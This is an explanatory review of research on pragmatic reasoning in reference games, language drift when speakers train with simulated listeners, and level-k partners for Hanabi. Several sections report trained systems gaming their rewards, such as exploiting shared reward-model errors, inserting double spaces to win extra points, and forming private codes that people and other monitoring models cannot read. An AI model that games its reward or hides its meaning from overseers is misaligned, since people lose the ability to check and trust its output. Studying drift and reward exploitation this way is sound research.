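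People show more reasoning in longer games, but they differ in how much. Franke and Degen had 51 listeners play 66 rounds each. In rounds with the same structure as the blue-square game, listeners chose the target 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. RSA fitted the average choices very well (r = 0.997), yet hardly any individual behaved like the average. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30% of listeners were literal, 56% were first-order and only 14% reasoned like L1. First-order listeners have to guess in the blue-square game because they assume the speaker picks true words at random, and such a speaker says "blue" equally often for both blue objects.

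*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) repeated the experiment with 254 people and replaced the original pictures of monsters and robots, which sometimes led people to the right answer through a superficial resemblance. Listeners chose the target in 62.1% of the harder rounds. About 34% behaved like literal listeners, 26% like first-order listeners and 40% like L1. People who did better on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding other people's mental states drew more of the inferences. The researchers found no effect of working memory.

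These estimates suggest that a speaker in the blue-square game should say "blue square". If L1 listeners always understand "blue" and everyone else guesses, "blue" earns at least as much as "blue square" only when at least 60% of people are L1 listeners, and both studies found fewer than that.

They also show how easily a designer can choose the wrong α. Fitting Franke and Degen's data gives α = 1.60 if we assume every listener is L1, and α = 5.86 if the model allows three types of listener. In the blue-square game with equal priors, an L1 listener with α = 1.60 understands "blue" 67% of the time, below the 80% threshold. With α = 5.86, the rate is 97%, above the threshold. A designer who used the higher value but left out the other two types would therefore train the agent to say "blue". With all three types in their estimated proportions, "blue" succeeds about 57% of the time, which matches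 what people did.

Adding another level of reasoning has much the same effect as raising α. A listener who reasons about a speaker who reasons about L1 picks the blue square 64% of the time at α = 1, compared with 60% for L1. But no value of α can turn one type of listener into all the others, as Franke and Degen note, so a single tuned listener can't stand in for a varied population.

A person's depth of reasoning can change. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that listeners start with a strategy that takes little effort and move to a more demanding one only when the first gives no answer. Their simulation of this account reproduced the known differences between people. In a new experiment, people who generally persisted longer when looking for a solution also drew more of the pragmatic inferences.

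Experience as a speaker also helps listeners. In *Speak before you listen* (2021), Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues had 120 people play both roles, and those who began as speakers later chose the target more often as listeners. Playing more rounds as a listener did not have this effect. A simulated listener fitted to newcomers may therefore be too literal to stand in for experienced users.

The differences extend beyond reference games. When people are told something that normally goes without saying, such as that a shopper paid, they sometimes infer that the shopper doesn't usually pay. In *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, Liu and Demberg (2026) used people's scores on a reasoning test and how typical the event was to predict how often they would make this inference.

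### Simulated speakers for training listeners

The same equations can produce a partner for an agent that has to understand people. S1 plays the speaker, and the agent learns to pick the target. S1 has stronger evidence behind it as a model of people than L1 does. Franke and Degen classed about 84% of the people who played the speaker as S1 and only 4% as deeper reasoners. In the experiment on switching roles, S1's predictions correlated with speakers' choices at 0.98 or above. But these speakers could use only single words from a short list, so the results don't show how well S1 describes people who can phrase a message as they like.

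Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, studied communication between speakers and listeners that reason to different depths. Their speakers were exact RSA programs that named the colour of a shape, its kind or both. One, S1, expects a literal listener, while the other, called S2 here, expects L1 and so says less. With four other images on display, S1 used 1.24 words on average and S2 used 1.09. The listeners were neural networks that had to learn what the words meant.

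In one test, the researchers took a network that had learned the words as a literal listener and changed only how it reasoned afterwards. With S2 as the speaker, the network picked the right image 80.5% of the time as a literal listener and 81.2% as L1. With S1, the more explicit speaker, it scored 85.5% and 85.6%. Matching the listener's depth of reasoning to the speaker's gained less than one percentage point, while using the more explicit speaker gained more than four. The network knew the words imperfectly, so a second word helped even when reasoning could in principle have replaced it.

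Reasoning depth mattered more while the network was learning. Listeners that reasoned like L1 throughout training scored 84.8% after learning from S1 and 83.2% after learning from S2, while literal learners scored 80.7% and 79.1%. Both kinds of learner did better with S1, the more explicit teacher. But S1 was also the speaker in the test, which gave an advantage to listeners that had learned from it. Naszádi and colleagues did not test the listeners with people, so it's unclear whether S1 is also the better teacher for an agent that will work with terse human speakers.

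People respond to a speaker's depth. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues paired 96 people with a program that spoke like S1 and another that chose at random among true words. With both speakers, people mostly picked the object that pragmatic reasoning favours, but they grew more confident with S1 and less confident with the random speaker. They had little reason to change their choices, because the favoured object was the right answer two times in three even with the random speaker. A simulated listener with a fixed depth doesn't capture this change in confidence, which might lead a person to ask what the speaker meant.

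### Planning what to say and when

A speaker can also consult a model listener when choosing a message. *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (2020) describes a method from 2016 in which the speaker picks the message m with the highest value of S0(m | o)^λ L0(o | m)^(1−λ). S0 is the probability that the speaker would produce m by default, L0 is the probability that the listener would understand it, and λ sets the relative weight of the two.

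Choosing one message at a time is not enough when several things go wrong at once, because a long warning about one problem delays the next. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) built a planner that assists someone monitoring four drones, each with six properties such as battery level and altitude. Over seven time steps, two to four of these properties become critical. A full alert such as "drone 3 altitude" takes three steps to say, "altitude" takes two and a beep takes one.

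The planner estimates the effect of each alert as follows.

1. A model listener works out which property the alert refers to. It is first-order, so it reasons less deeply than L1, but its prior P(o) comes from what this particular user already believes.
2. The answer determines a, the share of attention that the user gives to each property.
3. The user's belief in the property's true value becomes a + (1 − a)b, where b is the earlier belief. For example, if a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a battery is low and an alert draws half their attention to it, the belief rises to 60%.
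4. The planner adds up the user's belief in the true values of all the critical properties at each step, and picks the sequence of alerts with the highest total.

In one scenario, the user already expects the first two of four problems. A version of the planner that ignores the user's beliefs and looks only one step ahead describes those two in full and scores 9.65. The complete planner beeps for the first, says "altitude" for the second, and has time to describe the third in full. It scores 12.29.

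Over 800 simulated trials, the complete planner scored higher than versions that lacked lookahead, a model of the user's beliefs, or both. Modelling the user's beliefs helped most when users already knew more, since they could make sense of shorter alerts. No people took part, and the planner had perfect information about the user's awareness and coming events.

There was reason to doubt that people would cooperate with such a planner. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability* found that people interpret a message less pragmatically when they believe a child sent it. In another experiment, participants did the same when told that a message came from ChatGPT, although they rated its ability highly.

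In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the unchanged planner with 114 people. Each person worked either with the planner or with a baseline that described every problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. People working with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, while those working with the baseline caught 78.5%. After an incomplete alert from the planner, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas the words alone would have led them to a correct choice 29.0% of the time.

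That success rate is much higher than in the blue-square game, probably because the task requires a different kind of inference. Listeners could complete "battery low" using the briefing they had just read and the numbers on the screen. They didn't have to reason about what else the speaker might have said, the step where most people fail.

The benefit appeared under different conditions from those the simulation had predicted. When the briefing covered only 30% of the coming problems, people caught 86.0% with the planner and 74.5% with the baseline. When it covered 75%, they caught 85.7% and 82.4%, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that this experiment used a different baseline, which used its time on whatever came first and mentioned only 38.3% of the problems missing from the briefing, while the planner mentioned 94.1%. The choice of problems, the timing and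 the wording varied together, so the experiment can't show how much the shorter alerts contributed.

The planner was designed to make people's beliefs more accurate, but the beliefs they reported after each scene were no more accurate overall than with the baseline. People may have acted on an alert and then forgotten it. The planner also had correct information about each user because the researchers had written the briefings. In ordinary use, an assistant would have to estimate what someone already knows, and if it overestimated, it would leave out words the person needed.

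## Keeping a trained speaker intelligible to people

Language drift can cause a speaker to produce messages that work only for its simulated listener. A hand-written lexicon rules out the crudest cases, but most simulated listeners are neural networks, which assign an interpretation to any string of words, even a meaningless one.

### How training finds nonsense that works

Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners!*, traced the problem to listeners that are too confident. In their reference game, the listener sees three images of coloured shapes, so a guess is right 33% of the time. The listener converts each image and the message into lists of numbers, or vectors, and gives an image a higher probability the better its vector matches the message's:

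L(t | u) ∝ exp(f(i_t) · g(u))

Here u is the message, i_t is image t, and f and g are the networks that produce the vectors. The three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the message is, so this listener has no output to indicate that it failed to understand. The speaker is trained to minimise −log L(t | u), which is close to 0 whenever the listener gives the target a probability close to 1, even if the message doesn't justify that probability.

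Wang and colleagues first trained listeners on captions such as "red square", then froze the listeners and trained speakers with them. The captions need only about 15 distinct tokens (words or pieces of words). When a speaker could use only those tokens, it succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it had trained with and 80% with other listeners.

The speaker then had the 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2 to choose from. The listener had not been trained on most of them, so its response to them depended largely on its network's random starting values. There are about 10^47 possible messages of up to ten tokens, and nearly all are meaningless. Training moves the speaker towards any message that happens to make this one listener choose correctly.

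The speaker with the large vocabulary scored 98% with its training listener on the training games and 94% on new games. With held-out listeners, which had learned from other samples of the same kind of caption, it scored 36% on new games, barely better than guessing. Only 1% of its tokens were words for shapes and colours. For a red shape, it produced messages like "suppressed suppressed Mix". Testing it on new games with the same listener would not have revealed the problem, because the code it had learned also worked in those games.

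### Why disagreement among listeners helps

The remedy that Wang and colleagues tested was to train the speaker with the average of several listeners:

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ L_j(t | u)

The listeners start from different random numbers and learn from different data. They all learn what "red square" means from the captions, but their readings of "suppressed suppressed Mix" are arbitrary and tend to differ.

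Suppose that, given a nonsense message, each of 30 listeners assigns 98% probability to one of three images, with ten listeners favouring each image. A speaker that trains with one of the ten listeners that favour the target has a loss of −log 0.98, or 0.02. If it trains with all 30, the average probability of the target is one third, so the loss is 1.10, the same as for guessing. Training with all 30 therefore removes the false reward for nonsense, while "red square" still gets a high reward from every listener.

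With 30 listeners, the share of shape and colour words rose from 1% to 48%, and the gap in accuracy between training listeners and held-out listeners closed. Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, a substitute that needs less computation. It makes many versions of one listener by switching off a random tenth of its units each time. This didn't help, even when they switched off 20% or 30%, probably because all the versions share one set of learned weights and so mostly share the same arbitrary readings.

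Using 30 independent listeners makes shared mistakes rare but doesn't rule them out. If each listener responded to nonsense by choosing an image at random, about one nonsense message in 2 × 10^14 would lead all 30 to the target. More than 10^32 nonsense messages would still work in a given game, although training is much less likely to find one. The speaker's messages were also some way from normal English. For example, it described a gray shape as "gray gray gray". No people took part in the tests.

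The method also depends on the listeners making different mistakes, which is harder to arrange when they all come from one pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this with reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of a person. With several reward models averaged together, the language model exploited their errors less, especially when the reward models had been pretrained separately. It still exploited the errors they all shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained with a group of evaluators improved at first, but later its accuracy on maths problems fell while the group's scores kept rising.

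*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how averaging judges cancels their individual errors but not the errors they share. For simulated listeners, the shared errors include those in the cognitive model itself. If every listener in the group infers more from a short message than people do, averaging them won't teach the speaker to say more.

### Grammar, word meanings and private agreements

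Drift can produce fluent sentences as well as easily spotted nonsense. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three kinds of drift, using a game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker describes one of two scenes so that the listener can pick it out, and a random guess is right half the time.

- **Loss of grammar.** A captioning model that trained further on the game's reward alone produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. A language model can detect this, because it gives such a sentence a very low probability.
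- **Change of word meaning.** Another speaker said "the tent is in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. The sentence is good English, so detecting the error requires a model that compares sentences with images.
- **Private agreement.** One speaker said "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both scenes. The listener that had trained with it still picked the right one, while a person could only guess. The two programs may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for a darker image.

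A private agreement between speaker and listener is the hardest kind of drift to detect automatically, because the sentence is still grammatical and true. Lazaridou and colleagues showed that it can develop even when the speaker only chooses among human-written captions of the target image. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the model listener identified the target 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also changed both programs' image-processing networks, the model listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

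Such agreements are useful when the person is part of them. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains speakers to develop them with a listener over repeated games.

### What people understood

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The table gives success rates on their more difficult pairs of scenes.

| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
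|---|---|---|
| Invented its own code from the reward alone | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model that never trained on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then trained on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Trained on captions and the reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Best speaker that chose among an unchanged captioning model's sentences | 83% | 86% |

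The captioning model that never trained on the game had no listener of its own, so the researchers trained one for it. The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. Every speaker whose captioning model changed in response to the reward during practice with a simulated listener did worse with people than the captioning model that never trained on the game. In a separate test of 50 rounds, people who chose the best available human-written caption for another person succeeded 97% of the time, so even the best trained speaker had room to improve.

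### Freezing the listener

The listeners in that table learned alongside their speakers. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained four of the speakers with a frozen listener, which had learned from human-written captions chosen to tell the scenes apart. With the frozen listener, success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty, from 81% to 86% for one that chose among finished sentences, and from 86% to 87% for the best speaker. Success fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker trained on captions and the reward together.

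Freezing the listener stops it from adapting to the speaker, but the speaker can still adapt to the listener's mistakes. The speaker that scored 68% with people scored 80% with the frozen listener. Wang and colleagues also froze all their listeners, and their speakers still learned nonsense.

A listener trained on broader data should make fewer mistakes for the speaker to exploit. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) trained a captioning model using a frozen, general-purpose image-retrieval program as the listener. The resulting captions were more plainly descriptive and helped people pick out the target image more than human-written captions did.

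Training with a frozen listener can't teach a speaker to include anything the listener doesn't need. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), a speaker summarised a passage for a frozen listener, which then answered a question about it. Removing common function words such as "the" from the passages barely affected the listener's answers, so the speaker had little reason to include them. Without a length penalty, summaries grew from about 50% to more than 70% of the passage's length. With a large enough penalty, they became telegraphic. A penalty for wording to which the listener assigned low probability had less of this effect, because dropping function words makes a sentence less probable. None of the speakers became more grammatical.

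### Penalties and images

A designer can also subtract points when the speaker moves away from ordinary language. One penalty measures how far the speaker's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Another uses a separate language model to measure how probable each sentence is.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested the second version in a translation game. One program translates French captions into English, and another translates that English into German. The first program's reward rises with the probability that the second assigns to the correct German sentence, and both programs learn. The researchers could measure drift directly because correct English translations exist. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

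| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| English writer frozen, German translator trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward and a language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Reward, a language model and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training on the reward alone improved the German but made the English worse. One English writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, and the German translator had learned to read it that way. Freezing the English writer prevented all drift, but the German score was 5.5 points lower than with the best method.

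The language model restored much of the grammar but favoured common words over informative ones. In one example, "an old man wearing a black jacket" lost the word "black". To correct this, Lee and colleagues added grounding, a reward for how well the English matched the captioned photograph. This restored "black", and they found no more cases like "punk". Grounding without a language model helped much less, with an English score of only 14.2. The method needs an image for every training message, so it can't help much with words like "tomorrow" or "because".

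Both constraints also improved the German, probably by steering the search away from poor codes. In the game with Mike and Jenny, the penalty raised success with people by seven points. It lowered success with the model listener by three points, mostly by removing reward that people would never have given.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language models that write out their reasoning before answering but earn a reward only for the answer. They prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward. They cite a consistent result from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that penalizing a model for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

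However, the proof measures how far the model's reasoning and answer together drift from what people would write. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so a model that is almost always right counts as having drifted even if its reasoning is perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that a model that writes humanlike reasoning and then correctly answers a problem people get wrong must be using the words in a new sense. That is plausible for some very hard problems, but it doesn't show that a speaker in a reference game has to succeed less often to stay readable.

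### Choosing among finished sentences

Reranking keeps the game from changing which sentences a speaker can produce. The speakers that did best with people in Lazaridou and colleagues' study all used it. In these speakers, a captioning model learns to describe scenes and is then frozen. For each target it generates 20 sentences, and the game's reward trains only a second component, which picks one of them.

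For each sentence, the best version multiplies the probability that the captioning model would generate it by the probability that a listener would pick the target after reading it. This resembles the RSA speaker, except that this speaker learns its model of the listener from the reward.

Reranking preserves grammar well, and preserves word meanings to the extent that the captioning model is accurate. It doesn't rule out private agreements, since "Mike has a hat" was an acceptable caption. The speaker also can't mention a difference that is missing from all 20 proposals. When rerankers chose from human-written captions instead, success with people reached 93%, which suggests that the quality of the proposals had limited their success.

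### Testing with listeners the speaker has not met

A held-out listener can reveal drift, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but doesn't prevent it. It works best when it has had no chance to learn the speaker's code. Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models on maths problems, five times for each model and method. For two of the three, models from separate reinforcement learning runs had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models from separate runs of training on worked solutions. Private codes that differ between runs make it harder for one model to monitor another, but they also make a model from another run a useful test for drift.

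A held-out listener is a weaker check on intelligibility if it can interpret messages that people can't. Sullivan and Koller mention research in which language models compressed text into a form that people couldn't read but other models could, with little loss. A listener is also a less reliable test for speakers that trained with it. Lazaridou and colleagues' frozen listener predicted human success well for speakers that had trained with other listeners, but overestimated human success by as much as 12 points for speakers that had trained with the frozen listener itself.

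### Learning from where a listener looks

The listener models described so far respond only to a finished message, but people start looking for an object while the speaker is still talking. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, used this behaviour to train speakers that describe an object in a photograph. They fitted a listener model to 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements as they heard descriptions. The model predicts where a person would look after each word of a new description.

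They compared four ways of turning the predicted gaze into a reward. One rewards every word if the gaze reaches the target at any point, and another does so only if the gaze ends there. A third rewards only the decision to stop and the words up to the first look at the target. The fourth rewards each word by how much closer it brings the gaze to the target.

For comparison, other speakers trained with an ordinary vision-language model as the listener. This listener had no gaze data and pointed at the object either once at the end of the description or after every word. Wright and Suhr then tested all the speakers with people, who heard the descriptions and clicked on the object.

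| Listener and reward | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, reaches target at any point | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze, ends on target | 77.7% | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze, words up to first look | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Gaze, moves closer with each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Pointing, correct at the end | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
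| Pointing, correct at any point | 85.0% | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Pointing, words up to first correct point | 66.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pointing, moves closer with each word | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Descriptions written by people | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Wright and Suhr report in their summary that gaze training cut descriptions to 4.0 words and raised success to 80.0%, but these results came from different speakers. The speaker that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, and the one that used 4.0 words was about as successful as the untrained model.

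The speakers learned different strategies depending on the rules for the listener's pointing. When the listener pointed only at the end, extra detail could help and carried no penalty, so descriptions grew longer. When one correct point anywhere was enough, every added word gave the listener another chance, and descriptions reached 24.4 words. One description even included the red box that marked the target for the speaker.

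When each word had to bring the gaze closer to the target, the speaker relied mostly on location, as people do. It described a bowl as "Bottom-left", where a person had written "bowl on bottom left". Its descriptions were short but more often ambiguous. The reward for words up to the first look at the target encouraged the speaker to stop too soon, because a gaze can pass over the target by chance. With that speaker, after the predicted gaze reached the target, it stayed there only 37% of the time.

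Much of the brevity came from the reward rather than the gaze data. Rewarding each word for moving closer to the target produced descriptions of about four words with either listener. The gaze data made a clearer difference when the reward only required reaching the target at some point. Descriptions were then 15 words shorter with the gaze listener than with the pointing listener, though success was 5 points lower. The gaze listener also seems to have been harder to exploit in one respect. With the pointing listener and the reward for moving closer, the speaker put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, apparently to give the listener extra chances to point. The double spaces sometimes split words and garbled the speech that people heard. The speaker trained with the gaze listener and the same reward never used them.

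Tests with a held-out machine listener, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, missed some of the failures. All eight trained speakers did better than the untrained model with this listener, but three of them did worse with people.

Wright and Suhr also tested simpler alternatives to gaze training, but only with Qwen. Adding a small penalty per word to the reward for pointing correctly at the end cut descriptions to 9.5 words and kept success with Qwen at 61%, compared with 52% for the gaze-trained speaker whose descriptions were of similar length. Training the original model to imitate about 90 human-written descriptions gave 60% success with 3.3 words, a higher success rate and shorter descriptions than any gaze-trained speaker achieved. Further practice with the gaze listener then made that speaker worse. The gaze listener needed eye-tracking recordings for 1,799 human-written descriptions,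 so imitating a few of those descriptions directly would have been much simpler.

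## Building partners that reason to a limited depth

People in reference games differ in how many steps they reason about the speaker. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, applies the same idea to any choice whose outcome depends on someone else. Designers can use its models to build partners that take one, two or three steps of reasoning.

### Two models of limited reasoning

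Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both begin with a level-0 player, who chooses without thinking about anyone else, usually at random. In a level-k model, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy model, each higher-level player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, describe the mixture with a Poisson distribution. The share of people at level k is

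f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups but assumes that nobody else reasons as far. The share that this player expects at a lower level h is therefore

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k − 1)).

The player then picks the action with the highest average payoff against that mixture. Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because each further step of reasoning should be harder to take than the one before. In this distribution, the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) equals τ/k, which falls as k rises.

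With τ = 1.5, levels 0 to 3 have shares of 0.22, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.13, and the remaining 0.07 are at higher levels. A level-3 player assumes everyone else is at levels 0 to 2. Those shares add up to 0.81, and dividing each by 0.81 gives the proportions this player expects to face: 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31.

The two models make different predictions in a guessing game where many people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

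| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In the level-k model, guesses keep falling towards 0 as the level rises, and 0 is the only rational choice if everyone else is rational too. In the cognitive hierarchy, guesses level off because even a sophisticated player expects some random guesses. The cognitive hierarchy's average guess across the whole population is about 33.5, and experimental groups typically average between 20 and 35. At higher levels, players' beliefs become more accurate in the cognitive hierarchy and less accurate in the level-k model. Camerer and colleagues note, however, that the two models fit human data about equally well.

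They estimated τ separately for 60 games. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In the guessing games, estimates ranged from about 0 for students at a community college to 3.7 for game theorists. When the same group plays repeatedly, guesses move close to 0. A τ of 1.5 is therefore a reasonable starting point for simulating people new to a game, but a designer who wants to simulate experts or practiced players has to estimate τ again.

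### Why level 0 matters so much

Camerer and colleagues call random play at level 0 a placeholder. In a coordination game, that placeholder can determine what every higher level does. Suppose two players can each take a safe option worth x points or cooperate, which gives each player 1 point if both do it and 0 otherwise. A level-1 player expects a random partner to cooperate half the time, so it cooperates only if x is below 0.5. If level 1 cooperates, higher levels have even more reason to, and if level 1 plays safe, so do they. With x = 0.6, everyone above level 0 plays safe, although both players would score more by cooperating. An agent trained with such partners learns to play safe, and changing τ only changes how many of them choose at random.

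The lever game described earlier, in which nine levers pay 1 point and the odd one pays 0.9, is even more sensitive. If level 0 picks at random, a level-1 player expects 0.1 points from an ordinary lever and 0.09 from the odd one, so it chooses among the nine ordinary levers. Every higher level does the same, so two strangers match one time in nine.

Now suppose level 0 picks the odd lever with probability s because it stands out, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The odd lever is the better choice for level 1 when 0.9s is greater than (1 − s)/9, or when s is above about 0.1099. Raising s from 10% to 11% therefore makes every level above 0 choose the odd lever, so they match each other every time.

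A salient default like this seems closer to how people behave, but the designer has to know what stands out to people, which can change with how the game is presented. Random play doesn't require this knowledge. It also has an advantage in Hanabi because a random player's hints carry no hidden meaning, so a level-1 player can use only the literal facts in them.

### Training a hierarchy for Hanabi

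The calculations above are short because the games have few actions. In Hanabi, each level has to learn its best response by playing. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained five levels for the two-player game as follows.

1. Make level 0 a program that picks at random among the legal moves.
2. Create a neural network for each of levels 1 to 5, with random starting values, and store copies on a central server.
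3. On a separate machine for each level, let level k play with the latest copy of level k − 1 and learn from the results.
4. After every 50 updates, send the new version of level k to the server and fetch the newest version of its partner.
5. At the same time, train one more agent as a best response to the whole set. It plays about 37% of its games with level 5, 37% with level 4, 18% with level 3 and the rest with lower levels.
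6. Stop after 24 hours and use the agent from step 5.

The levels are simulated partners, and the agent from step 5 is the one meant to play with others.

Cui and colleagues tested the agents with a clone of human play, fitted by behaviour cloning to 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. With the clone, the agents scored 3.70 at level 1, 9.95 at level 2, 13.38 at level 3, 14.09 at level 4 and 15.86 at level 5. The table compares the final agents with those from other methods, including off-belief learning, a related way of building levels.

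| Training method | Score with agents from other runs | Score with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Level-k, all levels at once, with the added best response | 23.29 | 16.59 |

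The other-play agents did well with each other and badly with the clone. They had learned to hint the number of a playable card almost every time, and a partner who expects something else misreads those hints. The added best response gained 0.73 points over level 5 alone, much less than the 2.83 points gained by training all levels at once.

### Why levels trained one at a time overfit

Sequential training follows the definition of the level-k model literally. Cui and colleagues trained level 1 for 24 hours, froze it, trained level 2 with it for 24 hours, and continued up to level 5. This took five times as long as training all the levels together and produced worse agents.

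A frozen partner has fixed quirks, and the next level learns to use them. Suppose level 2 happens to hint "red" more often when its partner's oldest card is playable. Level 3 can learn to play its oldest card after that hint, and level 4 can then learn to give the hint to get that card played. By level 5 the hierarchy contains a private convention, although nobody trained an agent with a copy of itself.

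The scores fit this account. A sequentially trained level-5 agent averaged 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. With agents from other runs, 19.8% of games ended with a third wrong play, compared with 0.4% with the training partner, although the rate varied widely between runs. In more than 90% of these losses, the agent had put a positive value on the losing move and negative values on harmless alternatives. Such estimates make no sense, which suggests that the agent was in situations it had never learned about. When all levels trained at once, the scores were 23.47 and 23.16, and the share of lost games barely differed between the two kinds of partner.

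In simultaneous training, each level's partner starts nearly random and gradually becomes more consistent, so the learner sees a wider range of situations. The learner also can't infer much from a single move, because the same move meant different things at different times. Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network to infer hidden information from level 1's moves. Its error was 1.58 when all the moves came from the final version of level 1, and 1.70 when they came from versions saved at different points in training. Training a speaker with many listeners has a similar effect.

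### Why the cognitive hierarchy did worse

The cognitive hierarchy scored 14.59 with the clone, 1.27 points less than the level-k agent trained at the same speed. Cui and colleagues used a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 and left out level 0. By their figures, the level-5 agent played about 74% of its games with levels 1 and 2. The added best response in the level-k set-up played about 74% of its games with levels 4 and 5.

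Training with weak partners teaches an agent to undervalue hints. A level 1 partner learned by playing with a random player, so its hints are a poor guide to what to play. An agent that often plays with such partners learns to trust hints less. It also learns to give fewer, because these partners don't use them well.

The problem is more with the assumed population than with the idea of a mixture. Some participants in economics experiments choose more or less at random, so a model of them should include such players. But people who play Hanabi on a website know the rules and want to score. With Camerer and colleagues' mean of 1.5 and level 0 included, a level-5 agent would play 23% of its games with a partner who moves at random, and such a partner usually loses the game within a few turns.

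### The failed attempt of 2020

Hu and colleagues had tried both models in Hanabi while developing other-play, but abandoned them. Their level-5 cognitive hierarchy agents averaged 7.22 points when paired with themselves and 2.04 with agents from other training runs. Training took several days, and the researchers blamed the slow progress on having to cooperate with a pool of primitive partners.

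Their level-k agents improved unevenly. In tests with agents from other runs, level 5 scored 6.14, level 6 scored 2.08, level 7 scored 6.28 and level 8 scored 1.82. Camerer and colleagues had pointed out a similar alternation in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market. If level 1 stays out of small markets, level 2 expects them to be empty and enters, level 3 expects a crowd and stays out, and so on. The cause in Hanabi may be different, but behavior can alternate between levels in any model where each player considers only the level just below.

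Hu and colleagues trained their levels one after another, which Cui and colleagues later showed to be a mistake. But sequential training can't explain the whole failure, because Cui and colleagues' own sequentially trained agents scored 17.17 at level 5 when paired with agents from other runs, nearly three times what Hu and colleagues' 2020 agents scored at that level. Cui and colleagues also used a different network and what they call "modern engineering best practices".

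The 2022 results show that failure in the lever game doesn't imply failure in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues had cited the lever game, where both methods necessarily fail, as another reason that failure in Hanabi should have been no surprise in hindsight. Reasoning upwards from random play works when the game itself supplies some meaning to build on. The ordinary levers are indistinguishable, so nothing can lead two strangers to the same one. A hint in Hanabi, however, states a fact about particular cards, which gives separately trained agents a common starting point.

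### What the results say about people

All the evidence for the Hanabi hierarchy comes from programs. The test partner was a clone, and its designers kept the version that scored best when playing with itself, which favours consistent play over the errors that real people make. The other-play results suggest caution about using such a clone in place of people. Hu and colleagues' board gamers averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent, while the clone averaged 8.55. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the board gamers kept their points in the 45% of games that ended with a third mistake, and the agents came from different training runs.

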